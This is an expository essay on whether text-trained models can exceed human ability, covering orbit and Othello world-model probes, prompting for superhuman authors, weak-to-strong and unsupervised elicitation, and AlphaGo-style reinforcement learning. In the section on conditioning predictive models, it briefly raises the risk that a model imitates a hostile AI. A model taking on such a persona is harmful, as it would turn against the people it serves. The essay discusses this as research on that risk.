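A model that only reads cannot learn facts that no text records or implies. The text doesn't prevent it from working out new consequences of what it has read, although some, like the factors of a 600-digit number, may require more computing than anyone will ever have. In pure mathematics nearly everything left to find is a consequence of the axioms, so a corpus that contains them sets no limit on skill there. Medical questions usually involve both unrecorded facts and consequences no one has worked out. Swanson could infer from the literature that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but he could not learn from reading how many patients would improve. A model that moved fish oil from 1,025th place to the top ten would save doctors about a thousand trials, but they would still have to run the last few.

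## Whether accurate prediction leads a model to the underlying laws

Kepler's laws follow from Brahe's records, so a model that only reads could in principle work them out. But training rewards a model for predicting the records, which it might learn to do without finding any law. Kepler himself predicted the positions of the planets very accurately without finding the law of gravity. His ellipses applied only to orbits, while Newton's law explained both the ellipses and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's law.

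### Ten million simulated solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets orbiting a star under Newton's laws. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either a week or six months apart. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and gave each value its own token, which produced 20 billion tokens in total. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

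The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it hadn't seen. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

### How the probe works

A physicist who knows Newton's laws can learn a lot from a few measurements, because the laws specify which quantities matter. For a planet and its star, these are the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity, which together make up the state. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should rely on the state when it has to learn something new about orbits from a few examples. The kind of rule that a learner tends to settle on when the examples allow many is its inductive bias, so Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. It has five steps:

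1. Choose the state to look for.
2. Invent 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In each task, the correct output is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each task.
4. Have every copy predict the output for the same set of unseen inputs, and record which inputs tend to get similar outputs.
5. Compare this pattern with that of an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the state directly.

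The probe only checks whether the network treats two inputs as alike when the oracle does. It doesn't score the copies on accuracy, because a few examples are compatible with many functions of the state. The orbit network often failed the check, giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths reveal those masses. The network still did badly, even though they made the test easier by showing it two correct outputs from every orbit. This result addresses the objection that the comparison with the oracle was unfair because the oracle received the planet's mass. The network couldn't work out that mass from the positions, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star.

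### Five wrong laws of gravity

The researchers then looked for the law itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force in about 10,000 solar systems, and gave it two correct values for each system on which they would test it. The masses don't change within a system, so all that remained was to get the dependence on distance right.

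To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of solar systems, and it returned a different wrong formula for each. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a predictor that received the true state.

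All five formulas describe the predictions of a single fine-tuned network, which doesn't necessarily contain five laws that it switches between. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so if the predictions don't follow any short formula, each sample will produce a different bad fit. We can be confident that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but much less confident about what they do follow.

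Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a smaller version of the test. The researchers gave them the positions in five solar systems and ten correct force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, but the models failed to recognise that it applied. This is only weak evidence about language models in general, because the test was small and current models are far more capable.

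A September 2026 article in China's Science and Technology Daily probably gives the wrong year for the experiment. It reported that Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, and his colleagues had carried out such an experiment "this July" (Zhang Jiaxin, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*), but the description matches the 2025 study. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports that the team presented that study at a conference in Vancouver in July 2025.

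### Structure that models do recover

Other experiments have found that models do infer things their training text never states. The best known use Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a model only on lists of moves. They could still read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to change a disc's colour, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is good evidence that the model had learned to represent something like a board and was using it to choose moves.

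Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello too. Their transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should treat these sequences alike. Write φ(x) for the board after the moves x, and m_D(x) for the model's answer after fine-tuning on a small set D, in which the researchers have given each board a random label of 0 or 1. The probe measures how often

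m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).

A second score measures how often the answers differ when the boards do, since a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first. Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the model's answers carry no information about the board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had not been trained on any Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

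By these measures, training on 20 million games did not make the model rely more on the board, and may have made it rely on the board less. But the training did help with real questions about the board. After fine-tuning to say whether there were more black discs or white ones, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. So the model had learned a good deal about the board, even though it didn't rely on the board when learning from only 100 arbitrary examples. The probe sets a high standard, and a model can fail it and still have learned some structure.

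The mistakes are consistent with this. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves, which is all it needs to predict the next legal move. A transformer can reread the whole list of moves at every turn, so it can leave a disc's colour undetermined until it matters.

Models can also infer a single hidden fact from many scattered documents. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. Afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could also determine whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was more complicated.

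Identifying Paris was much easier than discovering gravity. Distances to three known cities are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, and the models had already learned a great deal about Paris in training, so they only had to connect the code name to it. The orbit network's training data included no text about force, so the network had no concept of force to connect its data to.

### What had to change to get Newton's law

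In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest changes that would lead a transformer to the law of gravity, and found three.

Liu and colleagues started with how positions enter the network. When each of 7,000 values has its own token, the network starts with no information about which values are close together and has to learn this from the data. They examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network can't calculate 1/r² without a good measure of distance, so this might be enough to explain the earlier failure. They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

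This caused small errors to build up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the star or flew off into space. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than networks that used tokens, whatever the size of the training set.

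At this point the network had learned Kepler's description of orbits but not Newton's. Liu and colleagues could read the lengths of an ellipse's two axes from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit). The R² for the force was only about 0.9.

The last change was to let the network see only the two latest positions instead of 100. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is roughly

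r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM r(t) Δt²/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions can't predict well without working out that pull. R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the ellipse became harder to read off.

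However, the networks given more positions made better predictions. Fitting an ellipse to 100 noisy positions averages out much of the noise, while a force calculated from two positions is fully affected by the noise in both. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's, at least on this data. This is a serious problem for the idea that better prediction leads steadily towards deeper laws.

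The experiment shows that a fairly ordinary transformer can find the force without a built-in formula for gravity. But the researchers limited it to two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two. Their data were also simpler than Vafa's, with the same stellar mass in every system. They found the force in the network by looking for it, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

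Pablo Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravity from thirty years of real data on the solar system, but they gave their network more help by building in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

### Two rules that fit the same data

These results are compatible because very different rules can make almost the same predictions on the data a model has seen. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of timings of a one-metre pendulum, rounded to a hundredth of a second, and nobody pulled the pendulum more than 5 degrees to the side. One rule is that every swing back and forth takes 2.006 seconds, however wide it is. Another rule, the true one, is that wider swings take longer. At 5 degrees, the second rule predicts 2.007 seconds. Both predictions round to 2.01, so the two rules have the same loss on every entry, and training on more of the same kind of data would not favour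 either. At 90 degrees, a swing takes 2.37 seconds, and the first rule is off by more than a third of a second.

When several rules fit equally well, training tends to settle on the one that is easiest for that network to learn, which isn't always the one a physicist would find simplest. One formula covers every force in Vafa's solar systems, but training doesn't penalize a network for predicting positions with several local approximations instead. The simplest rule can also be wrong, as the pendulum shows.

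The easiest way for a network to predict accurately also depends on its design. Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on models that tracked an object moving among five positions on a line. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries memory from one step to the next, scored 0.78 for treating identical states alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although both models always predicted legal moves.

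These examples show why models find some hidden structures and not others. In Othello, the colours of most discs soon affect which moves are legal, so a model that ignored the board would make serious prediction errors. In the Paris experiment, one fact accounts for every distance, and it is hard to think of another short rule that would. But an ellipse predicts a planet's path just as well as the force on the planet does. If a second star came near, the ellipse would fail, while Newton's law would still work because one can add the two forces. A network trained only on planets with a single star never sees such a case, so not knowing Newton's law doesn't make its predictions worse.

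### What this means for Brahe's journal

In the Brahe example, a model learns to predict the positions of Mars better than Brahe, who recorded them. The orbit experiments make this more believable, since networks can clearly learn to predict the positions of planets very accurately. But the experiments also cast doubt on whether the model would learn why Mars moves as it does.

Kepler himself found a rule that fit for the wrong reason. Before he discovered the ellipse, he worked out a circular orbit that gave the direction of Mars to within about two minutes of arc on nights when the Earth was between Mars and the Sun. That would be accurate enough for the loss of 2 bits in the earlier example. But the circle put Mars at the wrong distance from the Sun, which causes errors on other nights, when we see the planet from a different angle. The circle would have predicted a journal of only the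 favourable nights as well as the ellipse, but it predicts Brahe's journal less well because that journal covers many other nights.

Accurate prediction still wouldn't force a model to discover that planets move in ellipses. Astronomers before 1601 described planetary motion with circles that move on other circles, and enough of these can match an orbit as closely as anyone likes. A model that kept adding circles could predict the position of Mars better than any astronomer of its time and contribute nothing to the theory. However, Liu and colleagues found that a transformer can arrive at ellipses without anyone building them in. Its task was much easier than Kepler's, though, because it learned from many different orbits with the Sun always at the centre of its coordinates, while Kepler relied on Brahe's observations of one solar system from a moving planet.

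Whether a model needs to learn the underlying laws depends on what we want from it. Someone who needs to know where Mars will be next month doesn't need the law behind its motion, but accurate prediction isn't enough for discovery. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that discovery is a matter of organising knowledge. They propose models built around mechanisms that can be reused from one problem to another, but haven't yet demonstrated that this works. Mullainathan would also judge an AI's theories by how simple they are and how much they explain.

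### What would count as progress

More data of the same kind would probably not help much. A model trained on ten million solar systems made nearly perfect predictions without learning Newton's law, and in Liu's experiments with tokens, the network's representation of distance improved only slowly once data was plentiful. To help, the extra data would have to include cases where the competing rules give different predictions, such as planets with two stars. A model that had learned the law should then need only a few examples of a new situation, far fewer than a model that relied on a patchwork of rules.

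Whether larger networks would learn the laws is a more open question, because both teams used networks that are tiny by current standards. To show that scale helps, someone would have to train a series of larger networks on the same orbits and find that they came steadily closer to the oracle in the probe, and that symbolic regression gave the same law for every sample. Better predictions alone wouldn't be enough. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking only whether AI had made the leap from prediction to understanding "so far", not whether it could.

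Changes to a network's design would be more convincing if the people who chose them didn't know the law in advance. Invented worlds make useful tests because a model can't look up their physics. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language models run experiments in simulated worlds and then state the law they have found. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments. It correctly worked out that gravity weakened in proportion to distance and not to its square, but it missed a constant push towards the north, and its explanation scored 4 out of 10. The part it got right came partly from its experiments and partly from what people had already written about ordinary gravity, as it also used a textbook argument about how gravity would spread out in two dimensions.

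## Getting a model to show more skill than its examples

Liu and colleagues found the force of gravity in their network, but the network only output a planet's next position because they had trained it to do that. Similarly, a language model could infer more than any writer in its training data knew and still write like one of them, because pretraining rewards it for matching whoever wrote each text. Researchers have tried to bring out such unused ability with prompts and fine-tuning.

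### Asking for a wiser person

The simplest method is to ask the model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Sutskever suggested this in the 2023 interview with Patel, relying on the model to extrapolate from how ordinary people act to how someone more capable than any real person would act.

This relies on the model generalising well beyond its data. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that Sutskever later said current models generalise dramatically worse than humans. His proposal assumed a good enough network, so the two claims are compatible, but the later one is a reason not to count on the proposal yet. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he also predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference without transforming what they can do.

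Models do learn part of the pattern, since they estimate how skilled an author is. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained to predict the next character in records of chess games. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, and was much more accurate than one using an untrained network's activity. In the model's last layers, this estimate of skill influenced which move it chose. Such a model will therefore tend to predict another poor move after a run of them.

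### The most plausible author

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, work out what an ideal predictor would do with a request for superhuman work. To such a model, a prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model has to infer how the text came about. They describe this in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. If x is the prompt, y a continuation and s a possible source of the text, then

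P(y|x) = Σ P(s|x) P(y|x, s), where P(s|x) is proportional to P(s) P(x|s).

Suppose one in a thousand papers that claim to prove a famous conjecture is sound. The prompt adds that a leading journal has accepted the paper, a statement that appears on 90% of the sound papers and 0.1% of the others. The probability that the paper is sound then rises from 0.1% to about 47%. A detailed prompt can therefore get expert work from a model that has read mostly amateurs. But if the proof is beyond every living mathematician, perhaps only one such paper in a billion is sound. The same statement then raises the probability to only about one in a million, so there is almost certainly another explanation for it.

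One explanation for the heading of an article from 2050 is that someone writing now is passing the article off as one from the future, so the model may predict what that person would write. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The effect was inconsistent, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

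The text may also be fiction or a joke. For example, a definitive textbook on an unsolved problem, with endorsements, could well be an April Fools' post. Hubinger and colleagues think developers can mostly solve this by attaching a date and web address to every training text, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source.

The remaining explanation for exceptional work is that another AI produced it. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Hubinger and colleagues treat this mainly as a danger, because the AI that the model imitates might be hostile to people. It could also let a model exceed human skill, since a model that attributes a game to a chess engine should predict better moves than any human would play. But this works only where superhuman systems already exist and the model has learned from their output;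 elsewhere, the model imitates an AI that people have imagined.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried a request of this kind, giving GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model began by writing that there is no single solution. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. They note that this may not have been the model's best attempt at one. These were single samples from a model that had already gone through post-training, so they illustrate the difficulty without measuring it.

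An ideal predictor's limit is still higher than the best living person's ability. A developer could ask a model for what a team of researchers would publish after years of uninterrupted work, if the model could do that work itself. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit of safe prompting at what any conceivable human society could produce, which would include the work of Sutskever's wise person. Real networks may also differ usefully from the ideal by extrapolating to greater skill where a perfect predictor would expect a hoax.

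### Asking for a higher rating than anyone has

Chess would be a good place to test this, because games come with ratings. The developers of Allie, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, gave it one learned vector for weak play, at a rating of 500, and another for strong play, at 3000. A player rated k gets a blend of the two:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

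A rating of 1750 blends the strong and weak vectors equally. The formula also works above 3000. A rating of 3500 makes γ equal to −0.2, so the blend is 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. This is roughly Sutskever's proposal in arithmetic form, since it continues in the direction that leads from weak players to strong ones. Nobody seems to have published how a model plays when given a rating above 3000.

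For a cleaner test, researchers could train a model on games by weaker players, rated up to 1500, label every game with the players' ratings, and then ask for play at 1600, 1700 and so on. Hubinger and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for prompts in general, asking for steadily more impressive work until the results stop improving. The existing chess experiments are close to this test but not the same. Zhang and colleagues capped the ratings but never showed them to their models, so the models' gains came from low-temperature voting alone. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a model that received ratings but gave them relatively little weight when choosing moves.

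If play kept improving above 1500, and by more than the vote explains, that would be good evidence that a model can extrapolate skill. But play could easily fail to improve even if the model had learned what makes a move good. For example, stronger players also choose different openings, and the model might exaggerate that difference while blundering as often as before.

### Fine-tuning with a weak teacher

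Fine-tuning can change what a model is trying to match, but someone has to supply the examples. If the model is better than its teachers at the task, their examples contain mistakes that it wouldn't have made. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 with a small model in place of the human teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and measured how much of the gap it closed:

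gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A student that copies its teacher exactly scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1. GPT-4 did better than its teacher, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. When an extra training term rewarded confidence in its own answers, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It scored much lower at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

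The likely reason is that the weak labels mostly identify the task, and the strong model already has much of the skill to do it. Burns and colleagues cautioned that human teachers might be a harder case. Human mistakes appear often in human writing, so a model trained on it may copy them more readily than a small network's mistakes. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues tested the case of a teacher who can answer only easy questions. Models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

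### Fine-tuning with no teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a project on which Burns also worked, did without the teacher altogether. Their base models produced their own labels for a set of examples, such as claims to mark true or false. The method looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels D is

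U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where y_i is the label on example x_i and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the labels on a set of sums follow whether the sums are correct, a model that can check sums will find each label predictable from the rest. Random labels would be unpredictable. Marking everything "true" would be perfectly predictable, so the second part penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true.

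There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, switch to the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
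5. Repeat until every example has a label, then fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a task at which base models are much better than people. The model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five annotators were right 60% of the time. The model was right 79.7% of the time with its own labels and 80.5% with the true ones. By Burns and colleagues' measure, with the annotators as the weak teacher, the model recovered 96% of the gap between their accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels. When they instead put the annotators' labels in the prompt, Wen and colleagues found that the model fell well short of this.

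The human score is a rough estimate, because it comes from only 100 pairs of posts and the annotators, recruited online, had no special training in the task. But sampling error on 100 pairs is about 5 percentage points, too little to explain a gap of 20. It also makes sense that a base model would be good at this, because knowing who wrote a text helps it predict the next word, just as estimating a player's rating helps a chess model predict moves. Inferring the author keeps a model's chess at the player's level, but here it has produced an ability that the annotators lacked.

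The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, bear more directly on the ceiling argument. When Wen and colleagues simply asked a base model with 70 billion parameters whether an answer was correct, it was right about 60% of the time. After training on its own labels, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% after training on the true labels. So the model could tell most of these misconceptions from the truth, though its ordinary output didn't show it. Some of the questions and answers may have been in its pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect. They argue that its poor initial score makes this less of a worry, but the model could also have memorised answers that it didn't use until training brought them out.

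The method fails when nothing indicates which concept the user has in mind. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and its answers matched theirs no more often than chance. Many ways of labelling poems are consistent, and the method settles on one that the model readily connects with the question, probably something like ordinary literary quality. The same thing could happen with an ability beyond the human level. If a model had worked out a better test of a scientific theory than any in its training data, a search for mutually predictable labels might still settle on the familiar human test.

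### Post-training makes models less like people

Ordinary post-training also changes what a model's output is meant to match. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* by calculating each model's loss on participants' responses, using transcripts of psychology experiments on 208,021 people. In one experiment, people judged whether compound words exist in English, and one participant rejected "seaplane". To predict such responses, a model has to assign some probability to mistakes.

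In nearly every comparison, the post-trained model predicted people worse than its base model did. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people, as the ceiling argument implies.

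This effect may come partly from post-training making models more certain of their favourite answer, much as a low temperature does. But post-training must also change which answer a model prefers, because Binz and colleagues found that the favourite answer matched people's responses less often afterwards. Greater certainty alone would leave the favourite answer the same, so it would match as often as before.

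This shows that post-trained models respond less like humans, but not that they perform better than humans. A model that answered at random would also be less human-like. Binz and colleagues suggest that on reasoning tasks, training for correct answers overwrites human biases that the base model had captured. That is plausible, but they measured how well the models predicted people's responses, not how often the models were right. Further training can also make a model more human-like, depending on the data. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments, became better at predicting people's responses even in tasks that were new to it.

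Binz and colleagues also gave models each participant's details, such as age, education and any diagnosis. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. The result is mildly discouraging for the idea that describing a genius to a model will make it perform like one. However, age and education are weak predictors of how a particular person will answer, and the model already had that person's earlier responses.

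### Telling unused ability from missing ability

When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the training may have taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion parameters on labels it had produced itself. Its accuracy at checking solutions to school mathematics problems rose from 48%, about chance, to 77.0%. Training on correct labels instead raised it only slightly more, to 78.1%. Since the model reached 77.0% without being given any answers, most of the ability must have been there already.

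Failure is harder to interpret. The poem test failed even though any competent language model can find the word "sun" in a poem. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to judge chatbot answers. On two difficult sets of questions, most of these models did little better than chance, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. They think training without labels can fall short in such cases because the model's existing abilities limit it. The models may instead have had the ability, but the search settled on the wrong concept.

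One way to find out is to add correct labels a few at a time. A true-or-false label carries at most 1 bit, so 100 of them carry less information than a sentence of 20 words. That is enough to indicate which ability someone wants but hardly enough to teach mathematics. If 100 labels raise the score as much as 10,000 do, the model probably had the ability to begin with. If the score climbs slowly and the gains disappear on problems of a slightly different type, the labels were probably teaching it. (Researchers have a similar disagreement about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings them out.)

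A stronger test would control what the model could have learned in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain two networks of the same design, one on a full corpus and one on a corpus without the material needed for some skill, and then train both on the same few labels. If only the network with the full corpus improved, the improvement must have depended on something it had learned in pretraining. To test a superhuman skill, researchers would also have to ensure that no author in the full corpus had the skill, which is easiest with games by weak players or text about an invented world.

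## Whether going beyond human level needs training by reward

Prompts and self-made labels draw on what a network has already picked up from text. Reinforcement learning adds information about whether the model's own attempts worked, which the text doesn't contain. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI will need this to get far beyond human level. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning.

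### The experience argument

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people has made language models competent at a huge range of tasks, but they think imitation alone "likely cannot" make models superhuman at many important ones. Part of the problem is that text good enough to improve a strong system is running out. A fixed method for generating more text won't help for long, because a system that keeps improving soon outgrows it. A system that learns from its own attempts doesn't have this problem. In Go, for example, a program that plays against itself gets a better opponent whenever it improves.

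They also write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. This is true of anything that depends on a measurement nobody has made, but it is too strong for theorems, which follow from axioms already in print, and for links between published papers, such as the ones Swanson found.

Silver and Sutton's best point concerns post-training. When developers train a model on experts' ratings, the experts judge each answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. This limits the model, because it can't discover a strategy that the raters underrate. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from what happens afterwards. People can supply these too, for example by rating a cake after eating it rather than marking down the recipe after reading it.

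Without such rewards, they say, a system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." A system that learned to reason from people of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and people got past such explanations by testing ideas against the world. Kepler is a difficult case for this argument, because his discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse depended on observations, but someone else had made them.

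A better reason for a system to learn from its own attempts is that it makes mistakes experts don't. A weak Go program plays moves that no expert would and soon reaches positions that hardly ever occur in expert games, so it can't learn from those games what to do there.

Sutton went further in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that because they have no goal, no answer is better than any other. He also denied that imitation gives them even a useful starting point. He considers a starting point to be a first guess at the truth, and thinks a system can't make such a guess without some way of finding out what is true.

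The claim about prediction is wrong for text that records events. A model that predicts the next entry in Brahe's journal is predicting where Mars will be. But nothing the model does affects where Mars will be, and Sutton is mainly interested in the effects of actions. Records can be misleading about those effects. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients, for example, their notes might make the drug look harmful.

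Patel replied that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives training by reward something to build on. He added that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same training couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton answered that mathematics consists of working out consequences, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world responds. He conceded that starting from human knowledge isn't wrong in principle, but said that in practice, researchers who did so became attached to it and lost to others whose methods made better use of computing power.

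Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that never stop learning, so both have a financial interest in the argument. On *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton was more conciliatory and said that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining. They object to developers then freezing the network, so that nothing it encounters in use changes its parameters. Freezing the network may be a serious defect, but it doesn't limit a system to human level. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, with networks that didn't change during the match.

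### What happened in Go

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. In games it hadn't seen, its first choice matched the expert's move 57.0% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it had played more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

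This gain was clear but not huge, since by the paper's conversion a player who wins 79% of games is roughly one amateur rank stronger. The program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 also searched many moves ahead and used another network to estimate who was winning. That network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the reward-trained network had played against itself.

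Oddly, the search worked better when the original imitation network suggested the moves than when the network trained by reward did. The researchers presumed this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while training by reward concentrates on the single best one.

On their If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares use AlphaGo as an example of an AI surpassing the humans it learned from, and conclude that human data isn't the key limitation. But AlphaGo did so with the help of millions of games against itself, so its success doesn't show whether imitation alone would have been enough.

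In 2017 the team did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which gives it better move probabilities, π(a). After the game, training reduces

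(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, except that the network is predicting the outcome of its own search instead of a human's move. So AlphaGo Zero also learned by prediction, but the player it predicted was always somewhat better than its network alone. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network a better player to predict.

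After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 60.4% of moves on a test set from the Go server, more than any earlier program. Although this network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

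A program that starts from human games can still become superhuman. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then trained by self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training, but Master also used hand-designed features of the position, so we can't attribute the difference to the human games. Search also made a large difference. The larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the program that beat Fan Hui.

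The program also produced something like new ideas. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

Go suits this kind of training unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can look ahead knowing exactly what each move will do. Every finished game has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the program can learn from its very first game. Computers can also play games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in about three days, which would take a person playing eight one-hour games a day almost 1,700 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

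Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI works in Go and mathematics because people already know the rules. He said he sees no cases of a system learning a model of its world and then planning with it, though he allowed there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is probably one, since it learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it, although these are all games with a clear score.

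### Training language models on checkable answers

Some written problems share part of what makes Go easy. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey training of this kind, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common method has four steps:

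1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives attempt i a reward r_i, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can move at once.

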